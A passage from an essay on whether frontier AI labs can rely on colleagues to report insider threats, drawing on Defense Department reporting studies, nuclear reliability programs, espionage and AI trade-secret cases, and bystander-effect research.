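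The loose rule is more informative, though it can overcount matches because it would accept a report about a different offense if the category and date fit. Even so, at least two thirds of nearly every type of event had no matching report. The drug tests are the most striking case, because a laboratory result leaves little doubt about what happened.

### Who failed to pass the information on

The study didn't measure whether coworkers spoke up, so these figures don't prove that they keep quiet. At least one official already knew about each event in the study. The drug-testing program sends positive results to the person's command within six days, and commanders are responsible for reporting them. The team that checked the automated alerts had confirmed each person's identity and told the command. The command is also notified of unrestricted sexual assault reports. In many of these cases,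 coworkers may have said nothing or may have been the first to speak. If a sailor told a supervisor about a friend's drug use and the supervisor ordered a test, the event would still count as missing unless somebody filed the incident report.

The study shows that officials often failed to report known problems to the central system. Dickerhoof and colleagues call commanders "a critical point of failure" in reporting illegal drug use. Under the loose rule, 35% of drug discharges had matching reports, compared with 9% of positive tests. They suggest that commanders may wait for a wider pattern of misconduct before reporting, or may report when it helps support a discharge they already want.

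Jaros and colleagues interviewed 22 security managers, policy officials and others, mainly about mental health cases. Security managers said they hesitated to open incident reports of any type because of what might happen to the employee. One warned that a report "may ruin a person's reputation", even if officials later cleared the person. Another said that a contractor with an open report could not work on any contract in that part of the department. Four said they waited for a pattern before opening a mental health report. All of the security managers kept local files, many on paper, which could contain concerns that never reached the central system.

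Some of the missing reports may therefore be in local files, and some commanders may have dealt with the problem themselves. The 2019 study couldn't show whether either had happened, whether the missing cases were less serious than the reported ones, or whether any of them harmed national security. A lab has no reason to expect the same percentages, because about 95% of the people in the study had a military affiliation and the figures date from before continuous vetting replaced reinvestigations in the early 2020s.

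In a lab, too, a report can get lost in two places. As an invented example, if one in three employees who see something serious tell a manager, and one in five managers pass it on, the security team hears about one case in fifteen. Persuading twice as many employees to speak would raise that to two in fifteen. Getting every manager to pass reports on would raise it to five in fifteen, even if no more employees came forward. A lab should therefore find out where it loses reports before it starts a campaign urging staff to make more of them.

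In the missing-logs case, the engineer's manager may like the teammate, need the training run finished, and accept the explanation that the disk was full. That might be a fair decision given the available facts. But if another manager had accepted a similar explanation from the same person a month earlier, nobody would connect the two incidents unless both managers had recorded them in the same place.

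### Nuclear reliability programs

Personnel reliability programs, which date from the Cold War, are even stricter. They certify that people with access to nuclear weapons and other dangerous materials are fit for the work. Certified staff must watch one another and report signs that a colleague has become unreliable. If peer reporting works well anywhere, it should do so in these programs, because the danger is obvious and everyone on the team has accepted the same duty.

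The public evidence is not encouraging. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019), a paper on nuclear command, control and communications, calls the programs "imperfect solutions". It describes a 1991 review by Abrams of the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, which housed 1,700 nuclear weapons and about 5,000 service members. The program had certified just over a fifth of those service members. Within one year, certified members committed two murders, a murder-suicide and a suicide. Abrams treated all four cases as failures to detect a dangerous person.

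Four such cases among roughly a thousand certified people is a lot for one year. But one year at one base is weak evidence of how many unsafe people the program removed, and private violence is not the same as sabotage or theft. The review shows that certification can miss people in severe trouble, but it doesn't show that the program was useless.

Schouten also names colleagues' unwillingness to report as a major challenge in identifying insiders. In *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation*, Camp and Williams look at nuclear sites from the perspective of Sandia, a US national laboratory. They summarize an earlier guide in which Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan warn managers not to assume that background checks will solve the problem or that people will read red flags properly. Someone sabotaged the Doel 4 nuclear power plant in Belgium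 in 2014, and investigators could not identify who did it.

Camp and Williams complain that nuclear sites have few public cases to learn from. Sites may be reluctant to disclose incidents for fear of embarrassment, and the industry has a forum for sharing safety failures but not security failures. Frontier labs are in much the same position. A lab that copied a reliability program would be adopting something outsiders have hardly been able to evaluate.

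### What records reveal and what colleagues notice

Automated checks of official records are good at finding arrests, warrants, court orders and debts, including events in another state that no colleague would hear about. The software searches everyone's records in the same way, so the results don't depend on a colleague's courage or friendships.

Records are much less useful for conduct at work. Dickerhoof and colleagues had to leave most of the reporting rules out of their study, including those on misuse of computer systems and failure to report blackmail, because no database held the relevant events. The incident reports that Jaros and colleagues analyzed have a similar gap. Security managers filed 34% of them under criminal conduct and 20% under drugs, but only 5% under the handling of protected information and 2% under misuse of information technology. (A report could fall into several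 categories.) A frontier lab would care most about the last two. These figures don't show whether such misconduct was rare or whether people seldom noticed and reported it.

A financial check also works best against people who spy because they need money, and this motive became less common. Schouten cites a PERSEREC study of espionage cases in which 74% of those who began in the 1980s spied only for money. Among those who began between 1990 and 2007, 7% did, while 57% spied because of divided loyalties and 22% because they were disgruntled. Debt still made some of them vulnerable, so the checks had some value. But a coworker who eats lunch with an employee every day might know that they have come to hate the organization, which a credit record would not show.

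Colleagues can supply information that the government's records lack, though not reliably. The two sources fail in different ways, so there is good reason to use both. For the same reason, a large number of alerts is no evidence that a program can detect misconduct at work.

The Performance Accountability Council separates alerts that told officials something new from alerts about matters that the person or someone else had already reported. This split could show how often people report a problem before an automated check finds it, but the council publishes it only as a chart without exact figures and combines self-reports with reports by others.

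### What a private lab could copy

A lab can't search terrorism databases or compel a foreign bank to answer questions, and it can't withdraw clearances from employees who don't hold them. Some lab staff may hold government clearances for classified work, but the government vets them under its own rules, and the lab can't extend that vetting to everyone else.

A lab can buy a weaker version of the government's record checks. DISA's *What Is Continuous Monitoring?*, a page from a company that sells employee screening, describes services that repeatedly search driving records, professional licenses and other sources, and alert the employer to changes. US employers generally need an employee's written permission to buy background reports from such a company. If a lab with 5,000 employees received alerts at the government's rate, it would have to review about 57 every quarter. Hardly any would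 concern model weights or safety tests. A lab might justify such checks for the few people who can copy its most valuable models, but checking the whole staff seems a poor use of money and goodwill.

The lab's own systems are a better substitute for government databases because they record who copied a file, changed a permission or switched off logging, which official records miss. Dickerhoof and colleagues recommended that the Defense Department consider sending records of clearly reportable events straight into the security system, without waiting for a manager to decide. A lab could do this for a short list of events, such as copying weights to an outside account. The security team would then no longer depend on the engineer alone to learn about the missing logs.

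Directive 3 is a useful model for self-reporting if the lab shortens it drastically. Staff could report a lost device, a mistaken file transfer, or an offer of money for confidential information. The lab should leave out the foreign travel, contacts and relationships that make up much of the government's list. Many AI researchers have family abroad, and requiring them to report ordinary life would produce a great many useless reports and make them justifiably feel under suspicion.

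A central file is probably the most valuable thing for a lab to copy, and it needs none of the government's powers. Managers would have to record every serious concern in it, including those they had resolved, and a small team would look for connections. The security managers' experience suggests that an entry must not automatically block a promotion, a transfer or access to a project, or managers will go back to keeping private notes. The lab can still suspend particular access quickly when the facts justify it, as security managers did in a quarter of the Defense Department's incidents.

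A lab could also repeat the 2019 Defense Department study on itself with little effort. Once a year, someone outside the security team could take a list of confirmed events, such as shared passwords, bypassed reviews and unauthorized downloads, and check how many had reached the central file. For each missing event, they could ask the people involved whether a colleague or manager had known and what each had done about it. The 2019 study could not establish this because it had only the records. People would answer honestly only if they trusted the lab not to punish them for having kept quiet.

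## What colleagues noticed in espionage cases and what they did

Espionage investigations sometimes show what a colleague saw and how they interpreted it. Other records rarely do, though they can show that a report never reached the security office. The questions for each case are what people saw, how they explained it to themselves, whether anyone reported it, and what the organization did next. In several of the best-known cases, a colleague or relative did speak up and the organization misjudged the report or lost track of it, although people usually tell these stories as warnings about silence.

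### The same act, reported and excused

The case of Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst who spied for Israel in the 1980s, is the standard example of successful peer reporting. According to Wood and Marshall-Mies, Pollard had lied about his dealings with another agency, finished his work late, and requested so many Top Secret documents that logging them had become a burden on the clerk. His supervisor decided that he was a poor employee and resolved to get rid of him, but did not suspect a security problem. Then a coworker reported seeing Pollard leave the building late one Friday afternoon with a package of Top Secret papers and join his wife in a car. Investigators confirmed that he was regularly removing large quantities of classified documents.

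The coworker described an act, with a time and place, that investigators could check. The supervisor had more information but had treated all of it as evidence of bad performance. If the supervisor had managed to remove Pollard first, the Navy might never have learned what he had taken.

Jerry Whitworth was a Navy communications specialist in John Walker's spy ring, which sold secrets to the Soviet Union. His colleagues knew that he took classified material home, saw classified papers in his personal locker, and watched him monitor and copy a sensitive communications line without authorization. They assumed he was keeping his work current, and none of them reported him before his arrest. The FBI learned of the ring from Walker's former wife.

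We can only guess why a coworker reported Pollard's package while several of Whitworth's colleagues excused a locker full of papers. Whitworth's colleagues had an explanation that made him look conscientious. Pollard had already annoyed his boss, and perhaps other people too. If reputation made the difference, a lab should worry that its staff would report difficult colleagues and excuse popular ones for the same conduct. A rule about a specific act, such as copying files to an unapproved place, gives people a reason to report that doesn't depend on their opinion of the person.

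### Correct reports that went nowhere

Ana Montes, a senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), spied for the Cuban government from the mid-1980s until her arrest in 2001. In 1996 a colleague told a DIA security official that she might be under the influence of Cuban intelligence. The colleague was acting on a gut feeling, according to the FBI. The official interviewed Montes, who admitted nothing, and he filed the interview away. Four years later he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington. He remembered the interview and gave the FBI her name.

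Closing the matter in 1996 was defensible, because the official had only a hunch about a respected analyst and no act to investigate. A hunch shouldn't be enough to end someone's career. The report still proved useful because he had kept a record of it and was still around to connect it with the FBI's search. A lab can't count on one person to remember an old report, which is another reason to keep a central file.

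Camp and Williams's *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation* compares ten spy cases with seven thefts and acts of sabotage at nuclear sites. It treats Montes as a case in which a good reporting culture helped investigators, but she kept her access for about five years after her colleague's report, so this was a success by a fairly low standard. Only three of the ten spy cases had a strong reporting culture, and two of those ended well for the investigation. Counterintelligence professionals helped choose the cases for their lessons, so the numbers can't show how often reporting works.

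Robert Hanssen was an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, with long breaks, from 1979 to 2001. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that the bureau should look into Hanssen, after learning that Hanssen's wife had found thousands of dollars in cash at home. The FBI did not investigate. A few years later Hanssen broke into a colleague's computer and, when this came out, said he had wanted to show that the system was insecure. His superiors accepted this explanation. The Justice Department's inspector general criticized the FBI's handling of Hanssen in a 2003 review.

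Of these cases, the computer incident is the closest to life in a frontier lab. Security researchers break into systems to show that they are weak, and good ones sometimes do it without asking. Colleagues can distinguish this from a malicious break-in by checking whether the person told anyone beforehand or wrote up the flaw promptly afterwards. An explanation offered only after someone has noticed the break-in is much less credible.

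A colleague reported Aldrich Ames's unexplained wealth, although training material often presents him as a spy whose colleagues ignored it. Ames was a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house, on a salary of around $70,000, and he drove a Jaguar to work. Many colleagues accepted the explanation that his wife came from a rich Colombian family. But according to a Senate committee's 1994 report, a CIA employee who knew the couple told the agency's counterintelligence staff in 1989 that Ames was living far beyond his means. The agency opened a financial inquiry, which stalled when the investigator left for a long training course and then turned to other work. The FBI arrested Ames in 1994.

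The colleague was right about the money, which counts against the advice to keep private finances off a lab's reporting list. But the colleague knew what the couple could afford before the money appeared, and the sums were enormous. Few people know this much about a coworker's finances, especially in a lab where some staff have grown rich on shares. A lab could allow people to mention an extraordinary change in someone's circumstances without requiring them to watch for one. It would do more good to make sure someone takes over an inquiry when the investigator goes away.

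In the case of Glenn Michael Souther, investigators also made mistakes. Soviet intelligence recruited him in 1980, when he was a US Navy photographer in Italy. His ex-wife reported his spying to Navy officials in 1982, but investigators discounted what she said. When investigators interviewed a girlfriend of his for his clearance in 1983, she thought the conversation was more like a short interview for a job in a discount store. By 1984 Souther was a reservist at a Top Secret Navy facility that kept no record of who came and went, so he could come in at odd hours when nobody was likely to notice his activities. He complained about how the Navy treated enlisted people, bought expensive presents for friends and family, and told the same girlfriend that communism was "the perfect form of government".

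Over nearly a decade, Souther's Navy colleagues saw strange working hours, unexplained money, criminal behavior and suspicious foreign travel. According to Camp and Williams, none of them reported him. In 1986 investigators questioned Souther before gathering evidence, hoping he would confess. He realized from the interview that they suspected him, and he fled to the Soviet Union.

A report like the ex-wife's can be hard to judge, because a former spouse may know things that no coworker could and may also have a motive to lie. She was right, and so was Walker's former wife, but we can't tell from two famous successes how many bitter former partners accuse innocent people. The sensible response in 1982 was to check what she said where possible, without assuming that she was truthful or malicious. Labs might also consider whether relatives can reach their security teams, since a reporting form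 that requires a company login would have excluded both women.

### Colleagues who knew and kept it to themselves

Jack Teixeira's superiors saw much of his misconduct as it happened. Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He shared classified documents with friends in online chat groups and had no foreign handler. In September 2022 a superior caught him taking notes on classified intelligence and told him to stop. The next month a superior told him to stop studying intelligence that his job didn't require. In January 2023 someone saw him doing it again. The unit seems to have taken him for an overcurious technician, and his superiors suggested that he might retrain for intelligence work.

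The Air Force inspector general found in December 2023 that people in Teixeira's chain of command knew of as many as four suspicious incidents. A smaller group knew more and deliberately withheld details, partly because they feared security officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that a proper report from any of them would probably have ended the leaks several months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

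The estimate of several months is an informed guess about events that didn't happen. The fear of overreaction is better evidence, because these people held it at the time and it is consistent with what security managers told PERSEREC about protecting employees from an open file. The security office's reputation therefore affected what people reported to it. People who had already decided to deal with the problem themselves warned Teixeira, but he lost no access and did not stop.

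Colleagues stayed silent in other ways at the nuclear sites that Camp and Williams studied. David Dale, a temporary technician at a General Electric plant in North Carolina, came in with the night shift in January 1979 although he worked days. He showed a driver's license to get into a restricted area and took uranium dioxide from an unlocked store. People who saw him did not question why he was there. At Elektrokhimpribor, a Russian plant whose staff had suffered pay cuts after the Soviet collapse, nine people stole some of the isotopes it produced. Others knew and excused them, reasoning that there was no other way to make money. At another Russian site, the director ordered his staff to falsify customs forms, and they obeyed.

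In four of the seven nuclear cases, colleagues either knew about the scheme or saw suspicious behavior and did not report it. Each case calls for a different remedy. Dale's coworkers needed a habit of asking unfamiliar people why they were there. The workers at Elektrokhimpribor recognized the theft and sympathized with it, so better training in warning signs would not have helped. The director's staff needed someone above or outside the factory to report to, and they would have been whistleblowers rather than peer reporters.

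Jeffrey Carney, the spy who wished someone had told a supervisor he was struggling, was a US Air Force linguist who worked for East Germany. A colleague could have asked for help on his behalf only if his distress was visible. His account, given years later from prison, can't establish that it was, so the first of the four questions remains unanswered.

### Two cases from AI companies

A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential files to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and then set up his own company. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer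 by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Colleagues working near Ding would have seen hardly any of this. One exception was a former intern who, prosecutors alleged, swiped Ding's badge at the company's offices at his request while he was away, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. The first indictment dated this to December 2023, when the swipes made it look as though Ding was at work while he was in China. Nothing made public suggests that the intern knew about the theft. The request may have seemed like a small favor to a former mentor who was worried about a strict attendance policy.

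Swiping someone else's badge breaks a clear rule, and it would be among the easiest acts to recognize on a short list of reportable ones. But the intern had broken the rule too, at the request of someone more senior, and could not report Ding without confessing. If a lab wants employees to report such favors, it has to make admitting them safe, at least for those who come forward promptly. Even then, a report in December would have come too late to prevent the uploads. It might still have complicated Ding's exit, since he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer that month, less than two weeks before resigning.

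According to the indictment, Google itself noticed an upload of copied files in early December, and Ding told an investigator that he had saved them as evidence of his own work. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. It then searched his network history and found the rest of the copying. How Google learned about the presentation is not public, and a colleague's tip may have helped, but nobody has said so.

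In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He ruled that prosecutors had not produced enough evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but the theft convictions stood. Miller (2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

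Prosecutors with access to Ding's files, messages and business plans could prove what he did, but they could not satisfy the judge about whom he meant to help. A coworker has much less evidence and would be speculating if they answered a reporting-form question about whether a colleague may be working for a foreign government.

The OpenAI engineer charged in October 2026 has not yet stood trial. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the allegations. On September 30, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a port behind a conference room television. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded the engineer near it about half a dozen times that month, although he was not authorized to use the room. OpenAI says its AI models helped identify the device and who had planted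 it. The company then installed a camera in the room, and the FBI says it filmed him entering and checking behind the television.

The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, and that he is not charged with espionage. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the engineer stole customer data or source code.

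Staff found the device, but no public account mentions a colleague reporting his behavior. The complaint also alleges that he repeatedly used an office software tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms, and the rooms' capacities and calendars. Each request would look routine to a coworker who happened to see it, and the pattern could stand out only in a record of all the questions.

### What 83 cases have in common

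Individual cases can be chosen to fit a conclusion. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) instead examined every publicly known case that met fixed criteria. The person had to have taken material belonging to the US Defense Department without authorization, been arrested after November 19, 1985, and been convicted or pleaded guilty by the end of 2017. Eighty-three people met these criteria. Two researchers separately coded each case from public sources, and a third settled any remaining disagreements.

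In 32 of the 83 cases, someone noticed concerning behavior or a change in behavior before the arrest. Someone reported it in 23 of those cases, and the researchers found no evidence of a report in the other nine.

Where the public record shows that someone noticed, it also shows a report about 72% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with DCSA's *Exploitation of Insider Access*, a leaflet for contractors, which says that in most cases coworkers admit they noticed something suspicious and failed to report it. The leaflet gives no figures. The study can't settle the disagreement either, because "someone" could be a spouse, friend or stranger rather than a coworker, and a report could have come years after the first warning sign. But it does show that someone often reported a concern, even in cases that ended badly.

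In 21 cases, the person talked about the espionage to someone who was neither an accomplice nor a handler. Nine of them told professional colleagues and ten told friends. Such a remark is probably the best evidence a colleague will ever get because, unlike drinking or spending habits, it needs no interpretation. The study doesn't report how many listeners passed the remark on or how many took it as a joke.

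The table shows how often various signs appeared in the public record before the arrest. A person could show several.

| Sign before the arrest | Cases out of 83 |
|---|---|
| Kept protected material at home or in another unauthorized place | 65 |
| Showed financial warning signs | 21 |
| Talked about the activity to an outsider | 21 |
| Suffered a setback at work that contributed to the decision | 20 |
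| Showed signs of a psychological condition | 18 |
| Had problems with alcohol | 12 |
| Had problems with drugs | 12 |

The top row is less useful than it looks because the study only included people who had taken material without authorization, so nearly all of them had broken rules for handling secrets. Jaros and colleagues make the same point and add that by the time someone breaks such a rule, it is probably too late to prevent the crime. A colleague who reports it can still help end the crime sooner. Of the 79 people whose spying or theft the researchers could date, 32 stopped or were caught within two years, but 11, including Montes, continued for more than a decade.

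Private troubles appear much less often. Money was the most common motive (40 people), but few showed signs of financial pressure, and the researchers concluded that greed was a better explanation than debt. This gives limited support to leaving debt and drinking off a lab's list. Court files are much more likely to mention a stolen document than a drinking problem, so the true counts of private problems must be higher.

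The setbacks at work, which included demotions, revoked clearances and refused requests for leave, deserve more attention from managers than from coworkers. Revenge was a motive for 13 people. A lab may prevent some harm by treating people decently when it turns down a promotion or cancels a project, and this does not require anyone to watch a disappointed colleague. The lab should be careful about treating disappointment as a warning sign, because most of its staff will have lost an argument about research or safety at some point.

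The lessons from espionage cases that carry over to a lab are limited by how people took the material. The study had information about the method for 45 people. Seventeen carried documents out in a container such as a briefcase or gym bag, seven hid them on their bodies, ten used email or fax, and ten memorized the information. A coworker can notice a bulging briefcase, but Ding's uploads left nothing to see, and an engineer can leave with an unreleased training method in memory without anyone noticing. In seven of the ten spy cases that Camp and Williams compared, the spies used information they handled as part of their normal duties, which gave colleagues no reason for suspicion. Three others tried to get more than their jobs required, partly by asking coworkers for it as a favor, and this often made people suspicious. An odd request for access is therefore one of the few signs that colleagues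 encounter directly and that is plausibly connected to theft.

### Why caught spies are a misleading sample

All 83 people were caught, and the absence of undetected spies distorts the apparent rate of reporting. Suppose colleagues notice something odd about 100 insiders and report 30 of them. Investigators catch 20 of the 30 who were reported and 8 of the other 70. A researcher who studies the 28 who were caught will find that colleagues reported 20 of them, or 71%, even though colleagues reported only 30% of all the insiders they noticed.

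The study's 72% could therefore be consistent with many colleagues not reporting what they noticed. Other biases make reporting look less common than it is. Official reviews focus on failures, so they are more likely to record a missed warning than an uneventful report, and some reports stay secret to protect the people who made them. Nobody knows how these effects balance, so there is good reason to distrust both the optimistic reading of the figure and the pessimistic claim in the leaflet.

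Hindsight can also distort colleagues' memories of what they noticed. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure historical conflict and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. A colleague who learns that a coworker was a spy is in the same position. The colleague now sees the coworker's late nights as cover rather than dedication, and may sincerely remember having been uneasy about them.

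Hindsight may have shaped the evidence about Souther's unusual hours or Whitworth's locker. Those things happened, and the rules probably required someone to report them, but nobody can now know how strange they seemed at the time, among everything else that went on in the same offices. The report by Pollard's coworker is stronger evidence because it came before the arrest, so knowledge of the outcome could not have influenced it. The same is true of the reports about Montes, Hanssen, Ames and Souther.

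The most serious gap in the evidence is how often the same warning signs appear among honest employees. DCSA's leaflet lists depression, heavy stress in private life, financial trouble, past disciplinary problems, odd working hours and close family ties abroad among its warning signs, and says the signs are "generally consistent" from one insider to another. Even if that were true, they may be just as common among honest employees. The 83-case study can't settle this because it has no comparison group. It didn't count the loyal staff in the same offices who worked late, quarreled with their managers or had parents overseas, which would describe a large part of the research staff in a frontier lab.

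One innocent man's experience is on record because the real spy, Hanssen, was eventually identified. While Hanssen was still at large, the FBI became convinced that a CIA officer was the mole. When the officer passed a polygraph test, investigators took this as a sign of how well trained he was. They found a map on which he had marked his jogging routes and thought it showed sites for exchanging material with the Russians. The CIA put him on leave, and agents questioned members of his family. If Hanssen had never been identified, the officer might have stayed under suspicion for the rest of his life, and training courses might now present the map as a sign that his colleagues should have noticed.

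These cases can still show what is possible. In the Ames case, a correct report stalled because an investigator changed jobs, and in the Montes case, a hunch with no evidence behind it became useful years later. A lab can plan for both possibilities without knowing how common they are. But a collection of convictions can't show how often colleagues know, how often they keep quiet, or how much a particular habit should raise suspicion. To learn that, a lab would need to track reports from the day they are made, including all the ones that come to nothing.

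The engineer with the missing logs can help with this, with little effort, by writing a note today that records what they saw, what the teammate said about it, why the excuse seemed false, and anything that points toward an innocent mistake. If the teammate turns out to be a thief, the note will show what a colleague could have known at the time. If the teammate simply changed the wrong setting, the note will protect them from colleagues who later remember the events as more suspicious than they seemed.

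## Why people stay silent about a colleague

The engineer with the missing logs has seen something odd and heard an excuse that doesn't hold up. Many people in that position tell nobody. Psychologists have studied this kind of silence since the 1960s, when Bibb Latané and John Darley asked why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. They divided the decision to help into steps. A witness has to notice that something is happening, judge it to be serious and feel responsible before acting. *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* (2024), a study from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, applies the same steps to security at work.

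Employees also have to keep working with the people involved, so two more considerations matter in an office: what they could lose by speaking up, and whether anyone will act on what they say. People can stop at any of these five steps, and the security team can't tell which one because in every case it receives no report.

### Noticing

In one of Latané and Darley's experiments, students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Students working alone noticed it in about five seconds, according to an online textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico. In groups of three, more than twenty seconds passed before anyone noticed, probably because people think it's polite to keep their eyes on their own work when others are around. Office workers avoid reading each other's screens for much the same reason, which also makes them less likely to notice a colleague's misconduct.

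Security staff often can't tell whether a silent employee noticed anything. In March 2022, a foreign talent program, which recruits experts from abroad, emailed 57 MITRE employees. Only three reported it, according to slides from MITRE (2023). The others said they had deleted the email, ignored it or never seen it. Those who never saw it had nothing to report, and those who deleted it may have thought it was harmless. But some who did see it may have told the security team they hadn't, to excuse not reporting it.

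The engineer noticed the problem only because they remembered that the team had moved the logs to separate storage. A teammate who had forgotten the move would have accepted the excuse and never gone on to decide whether to report the problem.

### Reading it as serious

In Latané and Darley's smoke experiment, three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke within minutes, but someone reported it in only three of the eight groups of three. If each group member had kept the same 75% chance of reporting, at least one would have spoken up in about 98% of groups. Latané and Darley proposed that the students saw one another sitting calmly and each concluded that the smoke was harmless.

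Eight groups are too few to show how large the effect is, but it is easy to imagine in a lab. Suppose the teammate had announced in the team's chat that logging was off because the disk was full. Four people might read the message, see nobody object, and each take the others' silence as expert agreement.

MITRE tested how people respond to a much plainer warning. In 2020, as MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes, its psychologists chose 300 employees at random from a medium-sized company in the Washington area. They sent them LinkedIn messages from a supposed recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary. There were three messages, modeled on ones that real adversaries had used, and each went clearly further than the last. The psychologists then invited people who had reported the messages, and people who hadn't, to an hour-long interview with open questions and a 109-item questionnaire. They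 put the reporting rate at no more than 39%. (MITRE's 2024 study gives 35% for what appears to be the same experiment and doesn't explain the difference.)

This experiment tested whether people report being approached themselves, not whether they report a colleague. A report could not have hurt a friend or led to an innocent coworker losing a job. Most people still stayed silent, so loyalty to colleagues can't fully explain silence.

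Some of the 300 may never have opened the messages. Others may have taken them for ordinary recruiting, because fishing for secrets involves many of the same conversational techniques as networking. AI researchers presumably get many messages from recruiters, so they may be even more inclined to ignore one. Anyone who had replied to the recruiter might also have kept quiet out of embarrassment, which wouldn't affect a report about someone else. The 39% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people would report a colleague, although it's hard to see why reporting a colleague would be easier.

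### Feeling responsible

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom about problems at college. One of the voices, actually a recording, began to stammer and choke in what sounded like an epileptic seizure. The students could not tell how any other listeners were responding. Among those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure was 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and 31% among those who thought four others were.

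Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still torn about whether to help and had never decided against it. An engineer who hasn't reported the logs after a week may be in the same state. Students in the larger groups also said that the presence of other people hadn't affected what they did. On average, it had, which is a reason for caution about any survey that asks people why they kept quiet.

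Even when each person is reluctant to speak, someone may still do so. Darley and Latané give a formula for the chance that at least one of *n* bystanders helps, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is each one's chance of helping. If five bystanders each have a 31% chance, the chance that at least one helps is about 84%, almost the same as the 85% for one person alone, though help would come more slowly. The formula assumes that people decide independently, as the students in separate rooms did. In the smoke experiment, where people could watch each other do nothing, a group was much less likely to report the smoke than a single person was.

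Later research supports both halves of this. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of video recordings from several countries, which found that bystanders usually intervene in real public conflicts, and that someone is more likely to help when more people are around. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled decades of experiments and found that other people's presence makes an individual less likely to help, but that the effect is weaker when the situation is plainly dangerous. A gap in a log isn't plainly dangerous in the way a street fight is.

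*The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) is the closest test for an office. It surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company and ran experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. When several employees knew about a problem, each became less willing to raise it. According to Maryland Smith (2019), the business school where some of the research took place, this held even after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and thought it would make a difference. A problem that many employees know about can therefore go unreported to managers even when nobody is afraid to speak. The study covered work problems in general, though, and naming a colleague is presumably harder.

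In *Peer Reporting of Unethical Behavior*, Treviño and Victor (1992) treated peer reporting as a social act that the rest of the group judges. They predicted that people would approve of it more, and be more inclined to do it, when the misconduct threatened the group's interests or when reporting was part of a member's role. Two studies with invented scenarios gave mixed support, with results that differed between settings, and a survey in a real workplace gave some support. The idea is still plausible. If everyone on a team has an explicit duty to report a disabled log, an engineer who reports a friend can say it was required, which is much easier than telling the friend it was a choice.

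### Doctors who knew of an unfit colleague

A survey of American doctors shows several of these steps in real cases. For *Physicians’ Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences* (2010), DesRoches, Rao and colleagues wrote to a random sample of doctors in seven specialties, and 1,891 of the 2,938 eligible doctors replied. Of those who replied, 64% completely agreed that doctors should report every significantly impaired or incompetent colleague.

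Over the previous three years, 309 of them (17%) had personally known of such a colleague in their own hospital, group or practice. Of those, 67% said they had reported the colleague to a relevant authority in the most recent case.

The survey also asked all 309 whether there had been a time in those three years when they had kept quiet for any of several reasons:

| Reason for not reporting | Share of the 309 | Step in the decision |
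|---|---|---|
| Someone else was taking care of the problem | 19% | Feeling responsible |
| Nothing would happen as a result | 15% | Expecting action |
| Fear of retribution | 12% | Cost to oneself |
| It was not their responsibility | 10% | Feeling responsible |
| The colleague would be punished excessively | 9% | Harm to the colleague |

Doctors could choose more than one reason. The percentages include doctors who had reported their latest case, so each reason was probably more common among those who had not reported it.

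Edward Langston, a trustee of the American Medical Association, was more optimistic. American Medical News (2010) reported that he noted only 5% of all the doctors surveyed had failed to report someone they should have, and said the vast majority were doing the right thing. But most of that majority had never known of an unfit colleague, so counting them doesn't show how willing doctors are to report.

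A more serious objection is that nobody checked whether the colleagues were unfit. DesRoches and colleagues acknowledge that some of the supposed incompetence may have been a difference of opinion about a diagnosis. An AI lab would have the same problem with a survey about colleagues who "undermine safety", because some staff would count anyone who disagreed with them about safety. The doctors also described their own conduct, and the researchers expect that some doctors hid their failures to report.

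Some doctors avoided the choice by simply not sending patients to doctors who seemed unfit. They told DesRoches this in focus groups before the survey, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Many physicians don't want to rat each other*. The engineer could do much the same by quietly taking over the logging and never relying on the teammate's work again. That would solve the engineer's own problem, leaving even less reason to report, but everyone else would still be exposed.

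*The opioid‐impaired provider* attributes the gap between doctors' principles and their behavior to medicine's "hidden curriculum", meaning what trainees learn by watching senior doctors rather than from lectures. The same seems likely to apply in labs, where a new hire who sees respected researchers shrug off a skipped review will learn more from that than from the annual security course.

### Weighing the costs

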